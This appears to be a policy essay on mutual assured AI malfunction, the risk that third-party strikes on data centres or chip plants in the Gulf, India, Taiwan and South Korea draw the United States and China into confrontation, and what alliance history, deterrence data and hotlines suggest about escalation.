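Nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can usually tell who launched it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks these features. AI improves in small steps, so a rival has no obvious moment to act. An attack might also fail, because a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training run to another. They add that sabotage may itself be easy to deter, since the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

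Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. A country crosses it when AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. No one has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring nuclear retaliation.

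The reply about the red line is only partly convincing. AI already helps with AI research, and a rival watching from outside would have to judge when AI had taken over that research completely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether either had crossed the line.

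Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, raises a more basic objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither side would face a single moment when it must strike or submit. If both governments adopted MAIM anyway, each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what he and two colleagues had earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

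Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race to superintelligence causes this danger and that MAIM is only an attempt to put rules on it. They argue that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one had written the paper. This is probably true of espionage and minor hacking, which intelligence agencies carry out anyway. It is less clearly true of strikes on data centres, which most governments still regard as acts of war. If MAIM made such strikes seem normal before both sides had agreed on the rules, governments would be tempted to strike without any agreed limits to protect them.

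### Should allied data centres be easy to destroy?

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting a project so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. A defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralised. Mazarr takes almost the opposite approach, proposing that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States spread out, conceal and harden its data centres so that no one could gain much by attacking them.

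The war with Iran has pushed the UAE towards Mazarr's approach. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that data centres for frontier AI are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, but Emirati officials are now considering underground halls. They are worried about Iranian drones, but the halls would also protect against other attackers. If the UAE builds them, Chinese planners may wonder whether the Americans wanted to put part of their AI programme beyond China's reach.

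*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. This is a serious worry for the main American and Chinese training sites, but a weak reason to leave a data centre in Abu Dhabi exposed. As long as the leading American projects remain in the United States, protecting a foreign site takes little leverage away from China and makes it harder for a third country to start a crisis.

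### Why a third party's attack would be easier to misread

In a regime like MAIM, American officials would expect China to sabotage their AI. When a data centre failed, they would therefore begin the investigation more suspicious of China than they would be today. The effect of new evidence depends on how suspicious they were beforehand:

odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of it if innocent)

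As an example with invented numbers, suppose hackers wreck the cooling system of an American-run data centre in the Gulf. Investigators find software like that used in earlier Chinese operations, and judge that they would be twice as likely to find it if China were responsible than if it were not. This evidence doubles the odds of Chinese guilt. If officials had put the chance at 20%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. If they had started at 50%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%.

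| Suspicion before | Suspicion after the same evidence | How much likelier under guilt evidence must be to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 36 times |
| 50% | 67% | 9 times |

The officials who started at 20% still think China is probably innocent, while those who started at 50% think it is probably guilty. A third party trying to frame China could persuade the second group with much weaker false evidence.

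Some of that suspicion already exists. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, names China and Russia as examples of sophisticated adversaries that might steal from or sabotage AI data centres. The warning is sensible for a security engineer, but it could mislead a president during a crisis, because a list of capable saboteurs is not evidence of who carried out a particular attack.

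Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a dangerous project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. They are right about deterrence, but a government that has just lost a data centre still has to decide how to respond and against whom. If great powers can sabotage each other anonymously, a smaller state can also carry out anonymous sabotage and let a great power take the blame.

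A Chinese denial would be weak evidence of innocence if China meant to keep its sabotage secret, because it would deny an attack whether or not it was responsible. A government that uses sabotage as a warning, however, wants the victim to know who sent it, so it would probably admit responsibility in private, or at least hint at it. If Washington and Beijing had agreed on an escalation ladder in advance, as MAIM recommends, a firm private denial should therefore slightly lower American suspicion.

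Suspicion of China should also depend on what the data centre was doing. MAIM gives China a reason to attack a project that is close to superintelligence, but hardly any reason to attack a building that runs chatbots for Emirati ministries. Other countries could also have a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia might prefer a preventive war to falling hopelessly behind, and that a project that could escape human control might alarm even an ally. A careful investigator would consider all these possibilities, but officials in a crisis may judge too quickly. In October 1962, American officials took only hours to conclude, wrongly, that the loss of a single aircraft was a deliberate Soviet escalation.

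Washington would often be able to identify the attacker. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, write that the American government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to produce public proof. A president who was confident of the attacker's identity but couldn't convince allies might choose covert retaliation, which would not require public proof. But Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make some cyber and biological attacks very difficult to trace. Missile and drone strikes are usually easier to trace because radar can track the weapons and investigators can examine the debris.

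### What has the United States promised to defend?

American defence treaties with NATO members, Japan and South Korea apply to an armed attack on an ally's territory, so a missile strike on a data centre in Japan would count, even if an American company owned it. The treaties leave Washington free to choose its response. They are less clear about sabotage. NATO decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of mutual defence, and the United States and Japan said the same about their treaty in 2019, but none of them said how much damage an attack would have to cause.

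No Gulf state has such a treaty. Qatar has come closest, through *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*, an executive order that Trump signed in September 2025. It commits the United States to regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to American peace and security. The Associated Press's *Trump signs EO vowing to defend Qatar* links the order to Israel's attack on Hamas leaders in Qatar earlier that month and reports that its weight was unclear.

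*Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country but notes that the next president could easily reverse it. The order also allows Washington to respond by diplomatic or economic means, with military force only if necessary. A large data centre would plausibly qualify as critical infrastructure, and a missile strike on one would in any case be an attack on Qatari territory. The order is less likely to cover a cyberattack, because it refers to armed attacks. The 2026 war did not clearly test the guarantee, since the United States was already fighting Iran.

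Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *F-35, tank sales part of new US-Saudi Strategic Defense Agreement* (2025), it came with sales of F-35 fighters and about 300 tanks, and the Saudis agreed to cover some American costs. But the Middle East Institute noted that the summit ended without a clear public promise by Trump to defend the kingdom. The two countries signed a separate AI agreement during the same visit. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* describes its purpose as encouraging innovation through a long-term economic security partnership, which is not a promise to defend a data centre.

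The Saudis have reason to want something firmer. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit their oil plants and briefly cut the country's output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, but Washington blamed Iran, imposed sanctions and sent troops and air defences. The Middle East Institute writes that Saudis remember the United States doing nothing, which is a little unfair. But Washington did not openly strike Iran, even though the attack did far more economic damage than the loss of one data centre would.

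The United States has made weaker promises to the UAE and Bahrain than to Qatar. Under a 2023 agreement, the United States and Bahrain must meet immediately to work out a response if someone attacks Bahrain. In 2024 Washington named the UAE a "major defense partner", which means closer military cooperation but no duty to defend it. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* reports that Rubio reaffirmed the US commitment to Gulf security when he met the region's foreign ministers in June 2026. No public American promise to any of these states mentions data centres.

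Gekker and colleagues found that the US government has made no clear commitment to protect American companies' frontier AI systems either, or to punish those who attack them, and that no office is in charge of making one. They recommend a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. Balents (2026) adds in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* that American defence, diplomatic and development policies on AI infrastructure are poorly coordinated and sometimes undermine one another.

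Gulf governments hope that AI will bring them protection. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI depended on the Gulf, Washington might have to defend it whatever the terms of its agreements. This is a mild form of entrapment, in which the client makes itself valuable instead of starting a fight. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could lead the United States to make new commitments to defend them, and compares this to American dependence on Taiwanese chips.

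### The Gulf, western India and the chip plants of East Asia

The risk depends heavily on where the strike happens. The Gulf has the most ambitious plans for allied compute, western India is within range of a nuclear-armed enemy, and Taiwan and South Korea make the chips that all large American data centres need.

| Place | What an attacker could hit | Owners | Likely attacker | China's link to the attacker |
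|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gulf | 8–10 gigawatts of AI capacity, mostly still planned | Gulf state-backed firms such as G42 and Humain; American partners and cloud companies | Iran or armed groups it supports | Buys Iranian oil; Chinese companies have supplied satellite images |
| Western India | Several gigawatts planned at Jamnagar, with about 120 megawatts due in 2026 | Reliance, with Google as a partner | Pakistan or militants based there | Supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons |
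| South Korea | Plants that make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung | North Korea | Has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 |
| Taiwan | Plants that make most of the world's advanced AI processors | TSMC | China | China would be the attacker |

#### The Gulf

CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the projects announced by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for a combined 8–10 gigawatts. Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 AI chips through its partnership with Humain, a Saudi AI company, and Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh. For comparison, OpenAI and Nvidia plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would equal 2% of those 10 gigawatts, the finished one-gigawatt site 10%, and the five-gigawatt campus half.

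The Gulf's share may grow because Americans increasingly object to data centres near their homes. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. A separate survey found that opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. If American companies respond by building more in the Gulf, a future Iranian strike could do much more damage than the one in March. That strike hit three of the region's 233 operating data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*.

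China has some reason to want these projects to fail. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes American AI deals in the Gulf as a way to crowd out Chinese platforms. But China also buys Gulf oil and sells a great deal to the region, so a war there hurts it. Satellite images from Chinese companies have already given Washington a reason to suspect China of helping Iran. Of the three settings, the Gulf is where a regional strike on a data centre is most likely to lead Washington to blame Beijing.

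#### Western India

Reliance, the Indian conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, is building AI data centres at Jamnagar in Gujarat, about 200 kilometres from Pakistan. It already runs the world's largest oil refining complex there. In February 2026 Ambani said more than 120 megawatts of data centre capacity would come online in the second half of the year, with several gigawatts to follow. Google agreed in 2025 to build a cloud region at Jamnagar for Reliance, although Google's largest Indian project is at Visakhapatnam, on the opposite coast.

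The evidence of a Pakistani threat to Jamnagar is second-hand. In August 2025 the Indian news site ThePrint reported that Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief, had told guests at a dinner in Florida about a social media post showing Ambani's picture beside a Quranic verse. Munir reportedly said the post was meant to show India what Pakistan would do next time. Indian media took this as a threat to the Jamnagar refinery, but nothing in ThePrint's report concerned data centres. Guests could not bring phones to the dinner, so ThePrint relied on their memories, and Pakistan accused India of distorting Munir's remarks.

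Even so, an attack on the refinery could damage nearby data centres or cut their power. If Pakistan used Chinese missiles, India would probably accuse China of helping to aim them, as it did after the May 2025 crisis. Washington would have less reason to join in, because it has no duty to defend India, most of the lost compute would belong to an Indian company, and the Jamnagar site will probably serve mainly Indian users. The greater danger is that the same exchange of missiles would risk nuclear war, which would concern Washington and Beijing far more than the loss of a data centre.

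#### Taiwan and South Korea

Chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea matter far more to the AI race than any foreign data centre. TSMC makes most of the processors that American AI companies use, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that supply those processors with data. If a data centre burned down, its owner would lose the chips inside it, but the destruction of a chip plant would cut the supply to everyone for years. China would lose less than the United States, because export controls have already forced it to rely more on its own chips.

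A Chinese attack on Taiwan would put the United States and China in direct confrontation from the start, so it would not be catalytic escalation, in which a third party draws them in. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but American law requires it to keep the ability to resist an attack there.

South Korea is a better example. Several of its main chip plants are within about 100 kilometres of North Korea, whose rockets can reach them. If the North attacked them, the United States would have to consider its treaty with the South, and China its treaty with the North. Beijing could argue that it had no duty to defend an ally that had started the war, but in 1950 it sent a large army into Korea when American troops approached its border. A North Korean attack on the plants would probably be part of a much larger war, in which chips would be one of many reasons for Washington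 and Beijing to confront each other.

Chip plants are a poor trigger for a confrontation over AI. The greatest loss of chip production would come from an attack on Taiwan or South Korea, but such an attack would endanger relations between Washington and Beijing whatever the factories made. A strike on data centres in the Gulf could cause a crisis mainly about compute, but so far there is much less compute there to lose.

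### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

China also depends on compute in other countries. American export controls stop Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, so some have rented them in data centres abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia for this reason. The Cipher Brief describes a worry in Washington that China could get "backdoor" access to advanced chips through the Gulf.

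An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access.

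Beijing could therefore also blame Washington. Suppose an armed group bombs a data centre in Southeast Asia where a Chinese company is training its next model. Beijing would know that Washington had just tried to cut off that company's access by legal means, and might suspect that the bomb was the next step. MAIM would make this suspicion more reasonable because it treats sabotage as a normal response to a rival's AI project. Chinese investigators would also have less access to a foreign site than to one at home.

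The rule may also remove a small source of restraint. When American and Chinese companies rent chips in the same building, neither government can destroy it without hurting its own side, and an attack by a third country would hurt both. If Chinese customers have to leave, more foreign data centres will clearly belong to one side, and a regional enemy of the United States could attack those on the American side without worrying about angering Beijing. Washington still has good reasons to accept this risk, because the chips may help China's military.

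### What if everyone knows who did it?

Iran claimed the March strikes within days, and a government that wants to hurt the United States usually wants credit for it. If the attacker admits to the strike, attribution no longer seems to be a problem. Washington would retaliate against Iran and have no reason to act against Chinese AI.

This objection works well against the false-flag version of the argument, but less well if Washington thinks that China helped. Washington could know who fired a missile without knowing who supplied the guidance system or the picture of the target, or whether the supplier's government approved. But suspecting China of helping is a weaker reason to retaliate than suspecting it of attacking. Washington's only known response to China over the soldiers killed in Jordan was to show Beijing the evidence. Washington would be unlikely to react more strongly to Chinese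 help with an attack on computers unless the computers were very important.

A strike could set off a confrontation even if the attacker's identity were clear, by changing how the two powers treat each other's sites. After an Iranian strike on a large AI data centre, Washington might warn China that it would answer any similar attack on American compute in kind. Chinese leaders could take this as a threat against their own data centres and prepare to retaliate. The two governments would then have reached degree 2, open threats, even though both knew who had fired the missile.

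### Could the work move somewhere else?

When one site fails, its owner can move the work to another, as Amazon did in March for most of its customers. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out that compute, unlike oil, has no single place that an enemy could capture to control the supply. A company training a model also saves copies of its progress. If it keeps one in another country, a strike that destroys the data centre may set training back only a few hours, although the company would also lose the chips.

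Moving work to other sites depends on spare capacity. If a developer has ten equal sites, each running at 95% of capacity, and loses one, the other nine can take on almost half of the lost work, and the developer must drop or delay about 5% of its total work. If it has only two such sites and loses one, it must drop or delay about 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why the concentration of a company's compute matters more than the size of any single building. American developers today are much closer to the ten-site case.

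Foreign data centres also tend to do less critical work. Training a leading model requires a huge cluster, but the cluster doesn't have to be near customers. Inference, or running a finished model to answer questions, is faster when the data centre is close to users, so companies have a reason to put it abroad even if they keep training at home. According to The Straits Times, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. If the UAE lost that service, OpenAI could still train its next model in Texas.

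The distinction is weakening, though. Developers now use inference for research, and Brookings counts that work, like training, as part of frontier development. If thousands of AI agents were designing experiments and writing code for a leading developer in Abu Dhabi, destroying the site would slow the development of its next model, even if the model was being trained in America. MAIM's red line, AI that carries out AI research by itself, would also depend heavily on inference. A foreign data centre that began by serving local customers could come to give Beijing a reason to attack it and Washington a reason to retaliate. Neither a regional enemy nor anyone studying satellite images could easily tell when that had happened.

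## How often do regional wars draw in great powers, and what has stopped them?

The United States has signed defence treaties with more than 60 countries since the Second World War, so if small allies often dragged great powers into wars, the American record should show it. In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948, when the country formed its first peacetime alliance, to assess how far formal alliance commitments had caused American involvement.

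He found five possible cases in a 65-year period, or about one every 13 years: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thought even these were doubtful, because Washington also had other reasons to act, limited its help, or used its commitment to restrain both the ally and the enemy.

Beckley also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which Washington restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. He studied only conflicts that the United States joined, so he probably missed some that alliances helped it avoid. He blames most American overreach on American leaders, who defined the national interest too broadly and exaggerated foreign threats. Nixon and Kissinger's appeal to China in 1971 fits that description well.

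Tongfi Kim reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 article, *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States*. Researchers use "entanglement" when a commitment to an ally draws a state into a conflict, and often reserve "entrapment" for cases in which the ally's reckless behaviour brought on the conflict. *The Dilemma of Bilateral Asymmetric Alliances* (Ma, 2023) summarises Kim as arguing that a state that fears entrapment writes conditions into the treaty, and that a strong state has the bargaining power to insist on them. RAND's 2021 review of the research found no case of the United States fighting a war for an ally that had taken risks because of an American promise.

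Catalytic escalation includes both kinds of case, and on that broader definition the record is less reassuring. RAND concluded that entanglement was one cause of American involvement in wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two lesser conflicts in the Taiwan Strait. This list also has five entries, but it includes Korea and Libya instead of Bosnia and Kosovo. Such counts depend on judgements about leaders' motives, on which careful researchers can disagree.

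The political scientist Dan Drezner, quoted in The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, largely accepted Beckley's findings but suggested that Vietnam was a big exception. More than 58,000 Americans died there, so entanglement can be rare and still very deadly. The magazine itself argued that clients as well as allies sometimes draw the United States into conflicts it would otherwise have avoided. Armbruster and Friedman (2022), in *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?*, counted 51 countries that the United States must defend by treaty and also described "quasi-allies", which it supports without any such duty. The UAE and Bahrain fit the description of quasi-allies, so Beckley's finding about formal alliances is weak evidence about them.

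Informal clients may even be more dangerous than treaty allies. *How to entrap your protector* argues that when no treaty shows where a patron's duty ends, the patron can move from money to weapons to warships without ever reaching a point where it has clearly done enough. The article tests this only on the Crimean War, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

### Do promises to defend an ally prevent attacks?

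A patron that deters an attack on its client doesn't have to decide whether to fight. The best-known data on this kind of deterrence come from Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, who collected 58 cases of "extended immediate deterrence", in which one state threatened another and a third threatened to defend the target. The cases go back to 1885, according to James Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), so many predate nuclear weapons. Huth and Russett judged that the defender's threat worked in 34 cases and failed in 24 (41.4%).

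This figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the Cold War was, although Kempkey and colleagues cite it for that purpose. A failure means that the defender did not stop the attacker, whether or not two great powers then fought. Some of the defenders in Huth and Russett's data were not great powers, such as Egypt, which tried to deter an Israeli attack on Syria in 1967.

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) challenged the data more thoroughly. They accepted only ten of the cases as real tests of deterrence, and thought a threat had succeeded in at most two of those. In most of the rest, they saw too little evidence that the attacker seriously meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight. Huth and Russett replied that their critics had no consistent rule for judging leaders' intentions.

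*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) explained how both sides could get such different results from the same history. States choose which crises to start, so only a very determined enemy will challenge a patron's commitment that looks firm, and such an enemy is hard to stop. The firmest commitments may therefore fail most often once a crisis has begun.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 hostile states each have a potential target whose patron is firmly committed to defending it. Only five make threats, and three of those attack. The patrons fail to prevent an attack in 60% of these crises, but they prevent 97% of the possible attacks. Another 100 hostile states have potential targets whose patrons' commitment looks weak. Fifty make threats, and 20 of those attack. These patrons fail in only 40% of the crises, although almost seven times as many targets are attacked.

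A later study, *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, covers 1895 to 1985, uses stricter rules for choosing cases, and includes compromise as a possible outcome. These changes address some of the disputed cases, but nobody can list all the attacks that leaders considered and dropped. The 41.4% therefore covers only crises in which an enemy had already decided to test a promise, and can't be used to estimate how often a promise to defend the UAE would fail.

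### Korea, 1950

On 25 June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea. Within five months American and Chinese troops were fighting each other, and the fighting continued until the armistice of July 1953. About 36,000 Americans died, and by Beijing's count nearly 200,000 Chinese did too. No other regional war since 1945 has led to fighting on that scale between great powers.

North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, wanted the Korean War more than his patrons did. Stalin refused him more than once before agreeing in early 1950, and warned him that Soviet troops would not rescue him and that he would have to ask Mao Zedong for help. Mao consented in May. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea the year before and had no treaty to defend it. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa dates the US-South Korean defense treaty to October 1953, after the fighting had ended. The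 lack of a treaty when the war began is probably why Korea is missing from Beckley's five cases.

President Harry Truman sent troops within a week of North Korea's invasion of South Korea, largely because he feared that letting the South fall would encourage attacks elsewhere. He also sent the American navy into the Taiwan Strait, which Mao took as a move against China.

The United States and China could still have avoided fighting each other. By October North Korea's army had collapsed, and the American-led forces could have stopped at the old border at the 38th parallel. On 3 October China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, and officials in Washington distrusted the Indian ambassador and thought Zhou was bluffing. American troops crossed in force a few days later,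 and Chinese troops began entering Korea on 19 October.

Ma argues that North Korea entrapped China, and that a strong state is most at risk of entrapment when it expects its ally's defeat to make it much less secure and sees no good replacement for the ally. Chinese leaders feared having American troops on their border, and several of Mao's colleagues opposed going to war. But Mao had approved Kim's invasion, and the historian Chen Jian gives more weight to Mao's own revolutionary aims. The United States also chose to advance into North Korea after a warning. Kim's war made a clash between the two powers possible, but American and Chinese decisions brought it about.

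Both sides then kept the war inside Korea. Truman refused to let his commander, General Douglas MacArthur, attack China, and dismissed him in April 1951. Soviet pilots flew aircraft with Chinese and North Korean markings against American pilots. American officials knew this and kept quiet, because publicity would have increased the pressure to retaliate. The Korean War shows that great powers can fight each other without losing all control. But it is an imperfect guide to a war between two nuclear powers, because China had no nuclear weapons at the time.

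### What can a record of zero prove?

American and Chinese forces fought each other in Korea, so for the question of conflict between the United States and China, the Cold War record includes one great-power war. Kempkey and colleagues write that the Cold War produced dozens of proxy conflicts but no superpower war. They describe Korea as the closest call and say it ended in an armistice rather than a great-power conflict. That is right if only a full war between the United States and the Soviet Union counts.

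They argue the zero reflects successful crisis management, not low danger. In their model, pressure to escalate could have been common during the Cold War as long as leaders nearly always relieved it.

To get the chance for a single conflict from the model, we have to leave out the rate of regional conflicts and multiply the other three terms. Suppose, as an illustration, that great powers take opposite sides in 30% of regional conflicts, that serious pressure builds up in 10% of those, and that leaders fail to relieve it 10% of the time:

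0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003

The chance of a great-power war is then 0.3% per conflict. If AI made leaders three times as likely to fail, the chance would rise to 0.9%.

The Cold War record cannot tell us which of these figures is closer to the truth. Suppose there were 30 independent proxy conflicts and none led to a superpower war:

| True chance per conflict | Chance of 30 conflicts without a superpower war |
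|---|---|
| 0.3% | 91% |
| 0.9% | 76% |
| 3% | 40% |
| 10% | 4% |

Thirty conflicts have passed without a superpower war. If the chance of one were above roughly 10% per conflict, that record would be less than 5% likely, so by the usual statistical standard we can reject any figure that high. We can't reject lower figures, and a threefold increase in danger, from 0.3% to 0.9% per conflict, would be almost impossible to see in the record.

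The conflicts were also not independent, because the same two governments managed all of them and learned from each. If the 30 cases are only as informative as ten independent ones, the upper limit rises to about 26%. If we instead count Korea as one escalation in 30 independent conflicts, the best estimate is about 3%, with a plausible range from under 0.1% to 17%.

We also can't infer from the count of zero that crisis management deserves the credit. Suppose serious pressure built up in only 2% of the conflicts with great powers on opposite sides, and leaders failed to relieve it half the time. The chance per conflict would again be 0.3%. AI could not then triple the 50% failure rate, and the main worry would be that it might create more pressure.

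Kempkey and colleagues cite nuclear near misses as evidence that the pressure was real. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. At Malmstrom Air Force Base, where crews rushed to put new missiles on alert, a single crew could physically have launched them without authority. These are good reasons to worry about nuclear weapons, but a false alarm may have nothing to do with a regional war.

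Kempkey and colleagues also acknowledge that the terms may affect each other. A great power that gets deeply involved may also work harder to hide its role, which makes escalation less likely. Russia fought in eastern Ukraine through proxies from 2014, and the much larger crisis with NATO came when it invaded openly in 2022. If involvement and escalation are linked, the chance of escalation has to be estimated from conflicts where great powers were already involved, not from an average over all conflicts.

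They also offer a second model, for regional wars that damage relations between great powers without drawing them in directly. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect", which is 1 if regional wars make no difference. If great powers have a crisis once every five years and 2% of crises lead to war, the chance of war is 0.4% a year. An instability effect of 1.25 raises this to 0.5%. The formula gives the total chance of war, of which regional wars add only 0.1 percentage points.

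Kempkey and colleagues don't quantify either model. They judge it somewhat likely that the chance that a proxy war leads to great-power war will rise as AI advances, but accept that the increase may be small. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Loopholes in treaties

Beckley and Kim both credit treaty loopholes with keeping patrons out of unwanted wars. In autumn 2020, Russia declined to fight for its ally Armenia, saying that their treaty covered only Armenian territory and the fighting was in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region of Azerbaijan. RAND found that states whose allies promise help only under certain conditions have generally been less likely to start conflicts.

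The treaty the United States signed with Taiwan in December 1954 had a similar limit. It covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, but not automatically the small islands close to the Chinese coast where Taiwanese troops were under attack. President Dwight Eisenhower could therefore have let those islands fall without breaking the treaty. But such a limit does little unless the patron wants to stay out, and three months later, in the same crisis, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons in a war.

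Loopholes would probably matter even less in an AI crisis, because they excuse a patron from defending what belongs to another country. If a missile destroyed chips that an American company owned and needed, Washington would have its own loss to respond to, whatever it had promised the host country.

### Control over clients

Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, wanted to reconquer mainland China and needed American help. In letters accompanying the 1954 treaty, his government agreed not to use force from the territory it held without American consent, except in emergency self-defence. Ma writes that Washington repeatedly held Chiang back by threatening to reduce its commitment.

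The political scientist Victor Cha calls this use of alliances "powerplay". As Ma summarises Cha's account, the United States chose separate treaties with Taiwan and South Korea because a patron has more control over a client that depends on it alone than over a member of a group. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, showed why Washington wanted that control when he released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners in June 1953 to try to wreck the armistice talks. The promise of a treaty and a great deal of aid helped persuade him to tolerate the armistice.

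Control works only if the patron is willing to use it. In 1973 Israel depended on American weapons, but Kissinger kept the airlift going while Israel broke the ceasefire. RAND found that American attempts to restrain partners with aid have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Kempkey and colleagues credit almost the opposite arrangement, arguing that loose ties between patrons and proxies limited escalation in the Cold War because a patron could distance itself from what its proxy did. A patron cannot easily have both tight control and distance, because the more tightly it controls a client, the more its rival will blame it for the client's attacks.

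Washington has considerable control over a Gulf state that hosts American data centres, because the host needs US export licences for new chips. That control will weaken if American developers come to rely on those data centres, since withholding chips would then hurt those developers too. But the host would be the victim of the attack, so restraining the UAE would not stop Iran from firing. Beijing would have to restrain Iran, and although China buys Iranian oil, this gives it far less than a veto over Iranian missile strikes.

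Allies can also restrain their patrons. In December 1950, after Truman said he was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to argue against widening the war. Peh and colleagues note that weaker allies usually worry more about abandonment than entrapment, so they may be slow to object. But Gulf governments would have good reason to ask Washington not to turn a strike on their data centres into a confrontation with China, one of their largest customers.

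### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link carried written messages, which gave officials time to translate them accurately and think before they answered.

The hotline soon helped manage an attack by a third country. On 8 June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the *Liberty*, an American spy ship off the Egyptian coast, and killed 34 of its crew. Some American officials at first suspected the Soviet Union. Israel then admitted the attack and called it a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Kosygin, used it to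 threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting.

Johnson's message was believable partly because Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went. A Chinese denial of sabotaging a data centre in Abu Dhabi would be much harder to check. A hotline may therefore be more useful for explaining a government's planned actions than for proving its denials.

A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. The United States and China agreed to set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing withdraws communication when it is angry, the two governments may be unable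 to talk when they most need to.

### Time to investigate

American warning crews dealt with all those false alarms because they usually had a few minutes to compare one sensor with another. Faster weapons and automated decisions could shorten that time in a future war. But a strike on a data centre doesn't threaten a president's ability to retaliate, so waiting a week does little harm. Restraint should therefore be more likely after an attack on compute than after a nuclear alarm, unless leaders expect more strikes or think their rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

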